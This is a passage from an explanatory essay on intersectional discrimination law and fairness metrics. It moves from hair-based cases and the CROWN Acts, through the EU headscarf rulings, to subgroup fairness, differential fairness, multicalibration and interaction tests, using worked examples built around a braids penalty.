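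Jordan read *Price Waterhouse* more narrowly. In his reading, a remark about a changeable trait can help prove that an employer acted on sex or race, but this does not make the trait itself protected. Jones faced a rule that applied to everyone and, unlike Hopkins, did not have partners' remarks about how a woman should behave as evidence. He also doubted that judges could say which styles belong to which race. Scholars disagree about whether race is biological or cultural, and one author traces the first written evidence of locs to India. Jordan wrote that Congress should say so if the law was to cover culture.

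That worry about drawing boundaries is reasonable, but it doesn't justify ending the case so early. The company might have shown that it also turned away white applicants with locs. As Martin pointed out, the court had no evidence about how the company had treated anyone who was not Black.

Even if the company enforced its rule consistently, a ban on locs would take away one of the styles that suit tightly coiled hair, while having no effect on a person with straight hair who never wanted locs. Jordan accepted that this objection had a place in Title VII, but as a disparate-impact claim, in which the plaintiff shows that a neutral practice harms one group disproportionately and the employer then has to justify the practice. The EEOC had declined to bring such a claim, under which the company would have had to explain why a worker on the telephone needed short or loose hair.

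Jones herself petitioned the Supreme Court, asking whether an employer may act on a false racial stereotype simply because the trait can be changed, according to the Legal Defense Fund's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Catastrophe Management Solutions*. The Court declined to hear the case in May 2018. Greene argued in a later article that the Eleventh Circuit had worsened what she calls the "hyper-regulation" of Black women's bodies.

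### The CROWN Acts

State legislatures took up Jordan's suggestion before Congress did. California passed the first CROWN Act ("Creating a Respectful and Open World for Natural Hair") in July 2019. According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, the act changed the definition of race in the state's employment law and education code.

The acts make hair part of race instead of adding it to the list of protected grounds. The Illinois version, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg quotes it, defines race to include associated traits such as "hair texture and protective hairstyles such as braids, locks, and twists". Protective hairstyles shield textured hair from damage. Under such a definition, the plaintiff in *Rogers* would only have to show that the airline objected to her braids, not that braids are immutable or that Black people wear them more often.

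*Thirty states have passed a version of the CROWN Act* (Economic Policy Institute, 2026) includes in its total executive orders in Arizona and Kentucky and a Missouri law that covers schools but not workplaces. Without those three, the total is 27. The National Law Review counted 28 states, including Pennsylvania, whose act took effect in January 2026. Congress has not voted on the federal bills introduced in 2025. The institute estimates that almost 39% of Black women workers live in states without an act, including Alabama, where Jones applied for her job.

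### Darryl George and the length of locs

A definition that lists hair textures and styles may not cover head wraps, hair colour or hair length. Texas courts had to consider hair length almost as soon as the state's act took effect in 2023.

Barbers Hill, a school district near Houston, does not let boys wear hair that reaches below the eyebrows, earlobes or collar, even if they gather it on top of the head. Girls have no such limit. Darryl George, a Black student, wore long locs pinned up. The school kept him suspended on its premises or sent him to a disciplinary programme elsewhere. The district then asked a state court to confirm that its rule was lawful. At the short trial, the district's lawyers argued that legislators would have mentioned length if they had meant to cover it, and Judge Chap Cain agreed (The Texas Tribune, 2024).

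The legislators who wrote the Texas CROWN Act thought it unnecessary to mention hair length because they assumed everyone knew that locs need long hair, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas lawmakers plan to amend CROWN Act after court ruling* (2024). One of them, Ron Reynolds, testified that he wrote the bill because of how the same district had treated an earlier Black student, DeAndre Arnold (The 19th, 2024). The Black Parents and Families Collective (2024) and other groups argued in an appeal brief that keeping length is a core purpose of protective styling. The district replied that other students wore locs and complied with its length limit, according to ABC13's *Two-year CROWN ACT battle ends after federal judge dismisses lawsuit* (2025).

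The hair-length rule did not ban locs, since they can be worn short. But a boy who has grown his locs for years would have to cut off most of their length to trim them to the collar, and he cannot comb them out for school and restore them at the weekend.

George also brought a federal suit, arguing that limiting hair length only for boys was sex discrimination. In *George v. Abbott*, Judge Brown (2025) rejected that claim. The Constitution allows a public school to treat boys and girls differently only if doing so substantially serves an important purpose. Brown accepted three purposes: meeting the community's expectations, student success and discipline, and preparation for work. He noted that men make up 82.1% of active-duty service members and that the armed forces have stricter hair rules for men. He also cited *Willingham*, a fifty-year-old Fifth Circuit decision, for the point that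 employers may set different dress codes for each sex. The first purpose is close to circular, because a community's expectation that boys wear short hair is the stereotype that George was challenging.

In January 2026, the state appeals court declared the case moot because George had by then graduated elsewhere, Bloomberg Law reported in *Black Student's Challenge to Texas School's Hair Policy Tossed* (2026). The appeal therefore did not settle whether the Texas act protects long locs, a question that affects many schools. The American Civil Liberties Union of Texas found that 26% of districts limited hair length only for boys in 2022–23, according to another report in The Texas Tribune (2024).

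George's case has the same structure as the suits by Black women, with the sexes reversed. A Black girl with long locs could attend class, and so could a Black boy with short ones. The state judge treated the rule as one about hair length and the federal judge as one about boys, and neither ruling addressed how it affected Black boys in particular.

### The EU headscarf rulings

European courts have faced similar questions about the Muslim headscarf. EU employment law protects religion, so claimants don't have to prove a link between an unprotected trait and a protected one. The dispute is over which kind of discrimination a ban amounts to.

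Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of religion, and an employer can rarely justify it. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts people of one religion at a particular disadvantage. The employer may keep such a rule if it serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. A ban is therefore easier to defend if it counts as indirect discrimination.

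In *Achbita* (2017), the Court of Justice considered the case of Samira Achbita, a receptionist in Belgium whose employer dismissed her when she began to wear a headscarf. The company banned all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief. The court found no direct discrimination, because the ban covered every belief. The ban could still be indirect discrimination, but a wish to appear neutral to customers was a legitimate aim if the company pursued it consistently and applied the ban only to staff who met customers. In *Bougnaoui*, decided the same day, a French firm had dismissed an engineer after a client complained about her headscarf. The court held that a client's dislike of the headscarf does not make working without one a genuine requirement of the job.

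Together the two rulings gave employers a reason to write their rules broadly. A company broke the law if it gave in to a customer's objection, but it could defend a ban on all symbols adopted in advance, perhaps with the same customers in mind.

*WABE and Müller* (2021), two joined cases from Germany, narrowed that defence. WABE ran day nurseries and banned all visible signs of belief for staff who dealt with parents or children. The court required an employer to prove a genuine need for neutrality, for instance by showing that it would otherwise suffer harm. Müller, a chain of chemists' shops, banned only "conspicuous, large-sized" signs, which allowed a Christian to wear a small cross but excluded any headscarf. The court held that such a rule may be direct discrimination if its criterion is inextricably linked to particular religions. It was thus willing to look behind neutral wording,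 as the American judges in *Rogers* and *Catastrophe Management* were not.

Later rulings again gave employers more freedom to ban signs of belief. In *S.C.R.L.* (2022) the court confirmed that a general ban is not direct discrimination, even against a woman whose faith requires her to cover her hair. In *Commune d'Ans* (2023) it let a Belgian town ban such signs for all its employees, including those who never met the public, provided that the ban was strictly necessary and the town applied it consistently.

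Critics object that the Court of Justice analysed these cases as though religion were the only relevant ground of discrimination. Wolters, in *Beyond Silos*, notes this criticism of *Achbita* with regard to gender. Headscarf wearers are women, and in Europe many of them belong to ethnic minorities. In *WABE* the German court asked about sex as well as religion, and the Court of Justice replied that the directive before it did not cover sex. In *Commune d'Ans* a Belgian court asked whether a ban that mostly affected women was disguised sex discrimination, and the Court of Justice declared the question inadmissible. None of these cases relied on the separate directive that covers ethnic origin.

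Wolters describes two proposals for fixing this. Dagmar Schiek would reorganise equality law around overlapping "nodes" of race, gender and disability, so that a court could consider a headscarf ban under more than one of them. Iyiola Solanke would base the law on stigma, so that a court would look at the social meaning of a trait. It would then matter little whether the wearer could take the headscarf off.

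### Three ways to reach an unprotected trait

Courts and legislatures have handled traits that are not listed as protected in three ways. They can treat the trait as part of a protected ground, as the CROWN Acts do. They can treat it as a "plus" and compare people who share it, as in *Phillips*. Or they can set the trait aside and measure a neutral rule's effect on protected groups.

Two employers show how the techniques differ. Each has 400 Black applicants, 200 of whom wear braids, and 400 white applicants, 10 of whom do. Employer A, from the earlier example, marks down braids only on Black applicants. Employer B rejects everyone with braids and picks half of the rest.

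| Technique | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Braids count as part of race | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Braids as a "plus": compare Black and white applicants with braids | 40% against 50% | 0% against 0% |
| Effects: compare all Black and all white applicants | 50% against 50% | 25% against 49% |

The "plus" comparison finds a gap only at Employer A, because only A treats people with the same hair differently by race. Sofaer allowed the plaintiff in *Rogers* to pursue a claim of this kind of unequal enforcement. Such a claim is hard to prove with only ten white applicants in braids. If A had picked one fewer of them, both rates would be 40%.

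The effects test shows a gap only at Employer B, where the impact ratio is 0.51. It detects this gap because half of the Black applicants wear braids. If only 40 of the 400 did, B would still reject all 40, but the ratio would rise to 0.92 and pass the four-fifths rule. The test also lets an employer keep a harmful rule if it can justify it, and the EU court has accepted neutrality as a justification in principle.

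A law that makes the trait part of the protected ground covers both employers without any need for statistics. American law has long done this for religion. Title VII defines religion to include religious practice, and in *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a clothing chain could not rely on a neutral ban on headwear to turn away a Muslim applicant in a headscarf. An employer can refuse to accommodate a religious practice only if the accommodation would cause it undue hardship. The drawback of this approach is that someone has to define the trait in advance, and the definition may not cover a later case.

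Darryl George lost on the first technique because the judge held that the Texas act does not protect hair length. The second would have compared him with girls who had long hair, but *Willingham* was precedent against it. The third would have required figures comparing how often Black boys and other students were punished under the rule. Even with such figures, he could not have sued on effects alone under Title VI, the federal statute on race discrimination in schools that receive federal money. The Supreme Court ruled out such suits by private plaintiffs in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001).

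## Mathematical definitions of fairness across many subgroups

A court chooses which groups to compare after someone has sued, but an auditor must decide beforehand what figure to compare and which traits to build the groups from. Computer scientists have proposed three main criteria for checking many subgroups at once. Subgroup fairness and differential fairness compare selection rates across combinations of designated protected attributes. Multicalibration compares predictions with outcomes within groups that can be built from any feature in the data, so it can cover hairstyle even if nobody thought to specify it.

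### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues proposed subgroup fairness to prevent the gerrymandering they had described. For each subgroup *g*, the auditor computes a weighted gap:

weighted gap of *g* = (share of the population in *g*) × |overall selection rate − selection rate in *g*|

A classifier satisfies the criterion at level γ (gamma) if no subgroup's weighted gap exceeds γ. In the paper's example, a classifier accepts only Black men and white women. Black women make up a quarter of the population and have a selection rate of 0%, compared with 50% overall, so their weighted gap is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. The gaps for women and for Black people are both zero. A second version applies the same formula to false positive rates and counts only the people the classifier should have rejected.

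The weight keeps unreliable figures for tiny groups from dominating the result, but it also permits severe treatment of small groups. Weighted gaps also add up across groups. Suppose five two-valued attributes divide the applicants into 32 equal combinations. The employer selects 40% of the people in each of the 16 combinations that contain women and 60% in each of the 16 that contain men. Each combination has a weighted gap of 0.10/32, or about 0.003, but women as a whole have a gap of 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. An auditor who checked only the full combinations could therefore miss plain sex discrimination. The check has to cover all 3ⁿ conjunctions, including broad ones such as all women.

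Checking subgroups one at a time is easy for a few attributes but infeasible for 30, which give about 200 trillion subgroups. The difficulty is the time it takes to search them, more than the amount of data required. Kearns and colleagues note that the sample needed to estimate the weighted figures for all subgroups grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, not the number of subgroups.

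### Auditing as a guessing problem

The search is closely related to the machine learning problem of predicting a classifier's decisions from applicants' protected attributes alone. In the gerrymandering example, a good rule predicts "rejected" for Black women and "accepted" for everyone else. It is correct for Black women, Black men and white women, who make up 75% of the population. When the overall selection rate is 50%, a rule of this kind is correct with probability ½ + 2 × the subgroup's weighted gap, which here is 0.50 + 0.25. The subgroup with the largest weighted gap therefore gives the most accurate rule, so a program that finds the best rule also finds that subgroup.

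Learning theorists call this task agnostic learning, which means finding a good rule in a given class even if no rule in the class is perfect. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to a weak form of agnostic learning, in which the rule only has to beat chance by some margin. Each problem can be turned into the other with a limited loss in the size of the gap found.

Because auditing is equivalent to agnostic learning, standard learning methods, which often work well on real data, can also be used for auditing. But agnostic learning is very hard in the worst case, so auditing is too. Kearns and colleagues conclude that for some data no algorithm can audit all conjunctions in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. The same is true of halfspaces, which are groups defined by giving each attribute a number of points and including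 everyone whose total passes a cut-off. For example, "people with at least two of these three disadvantages" is a halfspace.

### Which hardness results still stand

Proofs of this kind show that auditing is hard if some other problem is hard, and in October 2026 one widely used hardness assumption turned out to be false. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent is of the order *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), which grows slightly more slowly than *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. Lower bounds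 that relied on the hypothesis, such as those on the time needed to find cliques in a network, can no longer be justified that way.

The main results on auditing do not invoke the hypothesis, though Kearns and colleagues are vague about whether theirs does. They refer only to "standard" assumptions and use a series of earlier theorems, so anyone relying on their result has to check the assumptions behind each one.

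The assumption is explicit in later proofs. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) relies on the hardness of the Learning With Errors problem, which also underlies modern encryption schemes. The task is to distinguish the noisy outputs of a hidden linear formula with *d* unknowns from random numbers. Researchers believe that no algorithm can do this in time 2^(*d*^0.9), or with any other power of *d* below one in the exponent. The new 3-SAT algorithm does not directly threaten that belief, because Learning With Errors rewritten as a 3-SAT problem would have at least *d* variables, and the exponent in the running time would still exceed *d*^0.9 for large *d*.

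Under this assumption, Hsu and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm for auditing halfspace groups can guarantee a useful answer, even when every attribute follows a bell curve, which usually makes learning easier. This holds even if the audit only has to detect whether a mistreated group exists, without identifying it.

They also found an exception for groups defined by a homogeneous halfspace, whose cut-off is at the centre of the data. On bell-shaped data, such a group always contains half the population, and they give a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the worst gap to any fixed precision. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, then showed that if Learning With Errors is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep its error below about 1/√(log *d*) as the number of attributes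 *d* grows. This leaves little room for improvement. The exception is of limited use for discrimination law, since race and sex do not follow a bell curve and few groups of interest make up half the population.

A search can still work well on an auditor's actual data despite the worst-case theorems. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) use a type of solver that handles yes-or-no choices and can prove that no better solution exists. They tested it on California census data, including one dataset with 12 protected attributes and about 56 million possible conjunctions. On samples of 50,000 people, the solver found the conjunction with the largest weighted gap and proved that no other conjunction had a larger one.

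They also compared it with the software of Kearns and colleagues, which uses linear regression to search for halfspace groups. The solver consistently found groups with notably larger gaps, although it ran out of time before proving that these were the largest. Hsu and colleagues had already pointed out that the regression heuristic has no guarantee, so an unfair group may exist even if an audit with that software finds none.

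### Training a classifier against an auditor

A company that fails an audit needs a way to build a fairer classifier. Kearns and colleagues treat this as a game between two programs, a learner and an auditor, which proceeds in rounds:

1. The learner chooses the classifier with the lowest total cost, where cost means prediction errors plus any fairness penalties.
2. The auditor finds the subgroup with the largest violation and attaches a penalty to it.
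3. The learner chooses again. Accepting or rejecting a member of that subgroup now has a different price, so the classifier changes.

Over many rounds, the average of the two programs' choices approaches an equilibrium, where neither program can improve its result by changing its choice. The resulting classifier's error rate is at most ν (nu) above the lowest rate the fairness constraint allows, and no subgroup's weighted gap exceeds γ by more than a multiple of ν.

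The guarantee assumes that both programs can solve their learning problems exactly, which can be infeasible according to the hardness results. The number of rounds is polynomial but large. The formula gives about 15 million rounds for 10,000 records, a ν of 0.1 and 95% confidence. The experiments therefore used a simpler version, which is guaranteed to converge only in the limit but was quick in practice. On a dataset about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes, this version approximately equalised false positive rates across halfspace groups and still made useful predictions.

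The method produces a random mixture of classifiers, so two applicants with identical files can get different decisions. The constraint also needs to be paired with an accuracy objective, because a classifier that rejects everyone satisfies it perfectly.

Němeček and colleagues use the same alternating training procedure but keep a single classifier. Their solver starts without fairness constraints, looks for the subgroup with the largest violation, adds a constraint for that subgroup alone and solves again. It never needed more than 47 constraints, even with millions of subgroups. On new data, violations somewhat exceeded the chosen limit but mostly stayed below 1.5 times that limit. The approach suits small models such as linear scores and decision trees, because the solver cannot handle a large neural network.

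### Differential fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, leave out group size and compare subgroups with each other by ratio. A procedure is ε-differentially fair (epsilon) if, for every outcome *y* and every two full combinations *i* and *j* of the protected attributes,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(*y* | *i*) / P(*y* | *j*) ≤ e^ε

The parameter ε is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between the rates of any two combinations, so it is zero when all combinations have the same rates. An impact ratio of four-fifths corresponds to an ε of about 0.22, since ln(1/0.8) = 0.223.

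The criterion can be much stricter than the four-fifths rule because it also covers unfavourable outcomes. If an employer selects 95% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio is 0.95, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the second group is rejected twice as often, so ε is ln 2, or 0.69. In an example from Foulds and colleagues, two groups' average test scores differ by two standard deviations. At their chosen pass mark, one group is three times as likely to pass, but the other is ten times as likely to fail, so the ratio of failure rates determines ε, which is 2.34.

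If a procedure meets the differential fairness bound on all full combinations of attributes, it also meets the bound on every subset of the attributes. Subgroup fairness lacks this property. A group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so merging combinations into larger groups cannot increase the largest ratio. With n binary attributes, the auditor therefore needs to check only 2ⁿ combinations instead of 3ⁿ conjunctions.

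A low ε for each attribute separately does not guarantee a low ε for the attributes combined. If a classifier accepts all Black men and white women and nobody else, ε is zero for race and zero for sex, but infinite for the two together, because some subgroups have an acceptance rate of 100% and others 0%. Foulds and colleagues give a less extreme example of a hypothetical university where ε is 0.23 for gender, 0.87 for race and 1.51 for both. One gender has the higher admission rate within each race but the lower rate overall, so an audit by gender alone would get the direction of the disparity wrong.

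They also trained classifiers for both criteria on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. These are the results at the strictest setting of each:

| Training | Accuracy | Largest weighted gap | ε | Largest ratio (e^ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 70.0% | 0.062 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| Subgroup fairness | 69.0% | 0.017 | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| Differential fairness | 68.6% | 0.015 | 0.21 | 1.2 |

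Training for subgroup fairness cut the weighted gap by almost three-quarters but barely changed the largest ratio. Training for differential fairness improved both but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. On a second dataset, on income, the differential method left ε at 1.60, which still allows a ratio of almost five to one, so a strict target in training does not ensure that the finished classifier meets it.

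A ratio can have an innocent explanation, such as applicants' choice of department. For such cases, Foulds and colleagues define a version that applies the bound within each department and takes the worst result. Meeting this bound in every department does not always mean that the university as a whole meets it, although they state that it does. Suppose one department admits 90% of its applicants and another 10%, regardless of gender. Both departments satisfy even the strictest bound, but if most women apply to the second and most men to the first, women's overall admission rate can be far lower than men's.

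### Longer lists and continuous attributes

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 make it practical to train models with more protected attributes, or with continuous ones such as age. These methods make predictions statistically independent of the protected attributes taken together, or as close to independent as the developer wants.

A common technique is to train a second model, called a discriminator, to predict a person's group from their score. If it cannot, the scores are distributed alike across groups. Doing this separately for thousands of subgroups is slow. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses one discriminator however many subgroups there are. The method covers every subgroup with enough members. It also covers each protected attribute by itself, because the subgroups it leaves out could otherwise hide a gap between men and women,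 for example. Its advantage over older methods was largest when there were many attributes and most subgroups were very small.

*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) handles age by adding a penalty based on distance covariance, which detects curved relationships as well as straight ones. Without sorting customers into age bands, an insurer could use it to keep premiums from depending on any combination of age, sex and ethnicity. The computing time grows with the square of the number of records, compared with the cube for an earlier method of similar scope. Ignoring constant factors, the earlier method would take about 10,000 times as long on 10,000 records.

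*MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) uses mutual information, which measures how much a decision reveals about a person's attributes. The paper tests the method on photographs of celebrities, predicting whether someone is smiling or what colour their hair is. The protected attributes are sex and whether the person is labelled "chubby". Few discrimination laws list body size, so the experiment shows that the mathematics is not limited to legally protected traits. But the procedure begins with deciding which attributes count as sensitive, and the training data must include a label for each of them.

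### The braids example with and without hairstyle

That first step decides the result for the employer from the earlier example, who selects 40% of Black applicants with braids, 60% of Black applicants without them and 50% of white applicants. The same decisions give these figures:

| Measure | Groups by race | Groups by race and hairstyle |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Largest weighted gap | 0 | 0.025 |
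| Differential fairness parameter ε | 0 | 0.41 |
| Mutual information with the decision | 0 | 0.01 |

When applicants are grouped by race alone, the results are perfectly fair by every measure. When hairstyle is added, ε is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, well above the 0.22 that matches the four-fifths rule. Black applicants with braids are a quarter of all applicants, and their rate is 10 percentage points below the overall rate, so their weighted gap is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025.

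A weighted gap is hard to interpret by itself. Němeček and colleagues prove that dividing it by the selection rate times the rejection rate gives the difference between the subgroup's share of the people selected and its share of those rejected. Here, 0.025/(0.5 × 0.5) is 0.10. Black applicants with braids are 20% of the people selected and 30% of those rejected. With a weighted gap of 0.025, the employer would fail if γ were set at 0.01 and pass if it were set at 0.05.

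The formulas can handle hairstyle, but only if somebody adds it to the list of attributes. A better search algorithm doesn't help, because even an exhaustive search of 56 million conjunctions covers only conjunctions of the listed attributes.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, define groups differently. Their criterion applies to scores that estimate a probability, such as the chance that an applicant would do a job well. It covers a collection *C* of groups, which can include every group that a certain kind of computation can identify from the data. For example, *C* could contain every group defined by a conjunction of four features, whether or not any of them is protected.

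A score is α-calibrated on a group if, for each value *v*, the true average probability among the group's members with score *v* is within α of *v*. It is α-multicalibrated if this holds for every group in *C*, apart from a small allowance for scores that few members have. Ordinary calibration on a few large groups is easy to abuse. A lender could give everyone in a poor neighbourhood the neighbourhood's average chance of repayment, which would be accurate for the neighbourhood as a whole but would penalise every resident who was a good risk.

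The following figures add scores to the braids example. The employer's software gives each of the 400 Black applicants a score of 0.3 or 0.7, and the employer selects those with 0.7:

| | Score 0.3 | Of these, could do the job | Score 0.7 | Of these, could do the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With braids | 120 | 40 (33%) | 80 | 60 (75%) |
| Without braids | 80 | 20 (25%) | 120 | 80 (67%) |
| All Black applicants | 200 | 60 (30%) | 200 | 140 (70%) |

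The scores are perfectly calibrated for Black applicants as a whole, but they are too low at both levels for those with braids and too high for those without. If *C* contains conjunctions of two features, and the data include race and hairstyle, then "Black with braids" is one of the groups and the scores fail the test, even if nobody suspected beforehand that braids mattered.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that repairs the scores:

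1. Start with any set of scores.
2. Search the groups in *C* for one where people with the same score have an average outcome more than α away from it.
3. Move those people's scores to the average outcome.
4. Search again, since a correction to one group can upset another that overlaps with it, and stop when no such group is left.

With α at 0.03, the loop would raise the scores of applicants with braids from 0.3 to 0.33 and from 0.7 to 0.75, and lower the other applicants' scores from 0.3 to 0.25 and from 0.7 to 0.67. The loop has to end because each correction brings the scores closer on average to the true probabilities, and that distance cannot fall below zero. For the same reason, this kind of fairness reduces accuracy very little, if at all. The method can turn any predictor into a multicalibrated one whose average squared error is at most 6α higher, and large corrections make the predictions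 more accurate.

The groups that the loop examines next depend on earlier answers from the same data, so it can end up correcting patterns that exist only by chance. The algorithm therefore computes its averages with a method from differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can influence the answer.

### The cost of covering every feature

Three protected attributes of two values each give 27 conjunctions. An applicant's file with 100 yes-or-no features gives about 63 million conjunctions of exactly four features. The basic algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of groups, so it is more than two million times as long in the second case. The bound on the data the algorithm needs depends on the logarithm of the number of groups, so it is only five or six times as large.

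A good learning method can sometimes find the miscalibrated group without checking every group. But multicalibration, like auditing for subgroup fairness, is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, in general, the running time must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. Their proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, so the collapse of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not remove its basis.

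The data requirement is more sensitive to precision than to the number of groups. It grows with 1/(α^5.5 × γ^1.5), where γ is now the smallest share of the population that a group may have. With both at 0.1, that factor is ten million. This is an upper limit for one algorithm, and a real dataset may need far less. Some of the requirement is unavoidable, however. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves a lower bound using groups built from error-correcting codes. For these groups, any multicalibrated predictor could be used to decode a hidden message exactly, and decoding it takes a lot of data.

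"All features" also means all recorded features, and an application form doesn't record whether someone wears braids. If the file includes a photograph, the pixels show the hairstyle, but *C* must then contain computations powerful enough to recognise it, which makes *C* much larger. The corrected score in the example depends on both race and hair. Title VII forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests on the basis of race, so an American employer might not be allowed to use the score.

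### Accurate scores and unequal selection

With the repaired scores in the braids example, an employer that selects everyone with a score of at least 0.5 still picks the same people, 80 of the 200 applicants with braids and 120 of the 200 without. The impact ratio is still 0.67, although exactly half of each group could do the job. The software rejects 40 of the 100 capable applicants with braids and 20 of the 100 capable applicants without them. Calibration allows this because it only concerns the average outcome among people with the same score. If another feature in the file could pick out the 40 capable applicants with braids who were rejected, and *C* included groups based on it, the loop would raise their scores. Otherwise, the loop cannot distinguish them from the 80 rejected applicants with braids who could not do the job.

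Selection rates can also diverge because groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecast that gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in one city and 20% in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts were well calibrated. An organiser with one event a day in each city, who cancels whenever rain is more likely than not, would still cancel all ten events in the first city and none in the second.

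They regard such differences as legitimate when the underlying rates really differ, as with a genetic disease that is more common in one population. Forcing the rates to match would make the predictions worse. Foulds and colleagues object that many differences in measured merit result from discrimination, poverty and stress. They argue that if potential is about the same in every group, outcomes usually should be too. They consider multicalibration a weaker safeguard because it concerns how reliable the estimates are, not who gets the job.

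For braids, the argument for equal rates is strong because hair has no bearing on ability in most jobs, though a difference in experience could explain a gap. Calibration cannot settle the question when the recorded outcomes are biased, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that their method does not address unfair data. Suppose "could do the job" means a good rating from a manager, and managers give lower ratings to Black employees with braids for the same work. A score that ignored hair would then count as too high for those employees, and the calibration loop would lower it. To avoid this, the employer would need a measure of performance that does not depend on what managers think of braids.

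## Statistical tests of intersectional claims and their limits

A large gap between two subgroups does not by itself show intersectional discrimination, because the separate effects of race and sex may together account for all of it. To test an intersectional claim, an auditor needs to predict the gap that the separate effects would produce. The subgroups must also contain enough people for the auditor to tell a real departure from that prediction apart from chance variation.

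### The interaction contrast

For two attributes with two values each, let p11 be the selection rate of people with both disadvantaged values, p10 and p01 the rates of people with one of them, and p00 the rate of people with neither. The interaction contrast is

p11 − p10 − p01 + p00

The contrast is zero when the two effects add. In the earlier example, the rates were 50% for white men, 40% for non-white men, 30% for white women and 20% for non-white women, so the contrast is 0.20 − 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.50 = 0. For the braids penalty, it is 0.40 − 0.60 − 0.50 + 0.50 = −0.20.

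Many audits use a simpler rule and report intersectional bias whenever a combination fares worse than each of its attributes alone. Non-white women, at 20%, meet this rule even though the attributes do not interact. The rule can also miss a real interaction. Suppose an employer selects 50% of people with neither of two traits, 60% of those with only the first, 40% of those with only the second and 42% of those with both. Adding the two traits' separate effects gives an expected rate of 50% for people with both, so the contrast is −8 points, but the rule does not flag it because 42% is higher than 40%.

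Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, measured how often the rule raises false alarms. They took AI models' questionnaire answers about invented people and rebuilt them so that each identity kept its own average effect but no two identities interacted. They made 150 such datasets, each with 738 subgroups defined by pairs of identities. Combined with a common significance test, the rule wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 subgroups per dataset. The test contributed to these false alarms because an ordinary effect of sex or religion is enough to trigger it. It shuffles identities at random among people to estimate what chance would produce if identity had no effect at all.

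Their replacement predicts each person's answers by adding up one coefficient for each identity. It then randomly flips the sign of each person's residual, the part of the answers that the prediction misses. Repeating this 2,000 times shows how large a subgroup's average residual can get by chance when identities have separate effects but don't interact. The test flags a subgroup only if its average residual is larger than chance would be likely to produce anywhere among the 738 subgroups. It raised an average of 0.09 false flags per dataset. When Rahul and colleagues added interactions of known size to the data, the test found 84% of them, compared with 32% for the simpler rule with a corrected significance test.

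### Why the scale matters

The contrast measures effects as differences in percentage points, but an auditor could equally well measure them as ratios, and the answer can change. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants with neither of two traits, 60% of those with either one and 40% of those with both. Each scale gives its own prediction for people with both traits:

| How effects combine | Predicted approval rate | Actual rate | Result |
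|---|---|---|---|
| Differences add | 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 40% | 40% | No interaction |
| Ratios of approval rates multiply | 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 45% | 40% | Worse than predicted |
| Ratios of odds multiply | 36% | 40% | Better than predicted |

Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, works with odds. The odds are the approval rate divided by the rejection rate, here 4 for people with neither trait and 1.5 for people with one. Multiplying the effects gives predicted odds of 1.5 × 1.5 / 4, or 0.56, for people with both traits, which is an approval rate of 36%. Two analysts with the same four figures could therefore disagree, without either making an arithmetical mistake, about whether the lender treats people with both traits worse or better than their separate disadvantages imply.

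Differences have the advantage of translating directly into numbers of people. A contrast of −0.10 means ten fewer approvals per hundred applicants than the separate effects predict. Ratios are consistent with the four-fifths rule and differential fairness, which also use ratios. Auditors should choose the scale before seeing the results, since otherwise they could easily pick the one that gives the answer they want.

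An interaction appears on every scale when a trait affects one group but not the other, or when it helps one and harms the other. The braids penalty and the gerrymandering example from Kearns and colleagues are both of this kind.

Interactions can also arise from turning a score into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose applicants' scores follow a bell curve, and each of two traits lowers the average by half a standard deviation, with no interaction between them. If the pass mark lets through 84% of people with neither trait, it lets through 69% of those with one and 50% of those with both, a contrast of about −4 points. If a stricter pass mark lowers these rates to 50%, 31% and 16%, the contrast is about +4 points. The contrast changes only because the pass mark does, since the employer's scoring is equally biased in both cases.

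Rahul and colleagues found the same effect when they rounded answers to a four- or five-point scale. Rounding alone moved about 3 of the 738 subgroups far enough from the additive prediction for their test to detect. The test then flagged at least one subgroup in 20% of datasets, and the published alternatives they tried did so in 73% to 100%. A small interaction in selection rates is therefore weak evidence that anyone treated people with that combination of attributes differently, unless the auditor can rule out that an additive score with a cut-off produced it.

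### Kanubala and Valera's simulated loans

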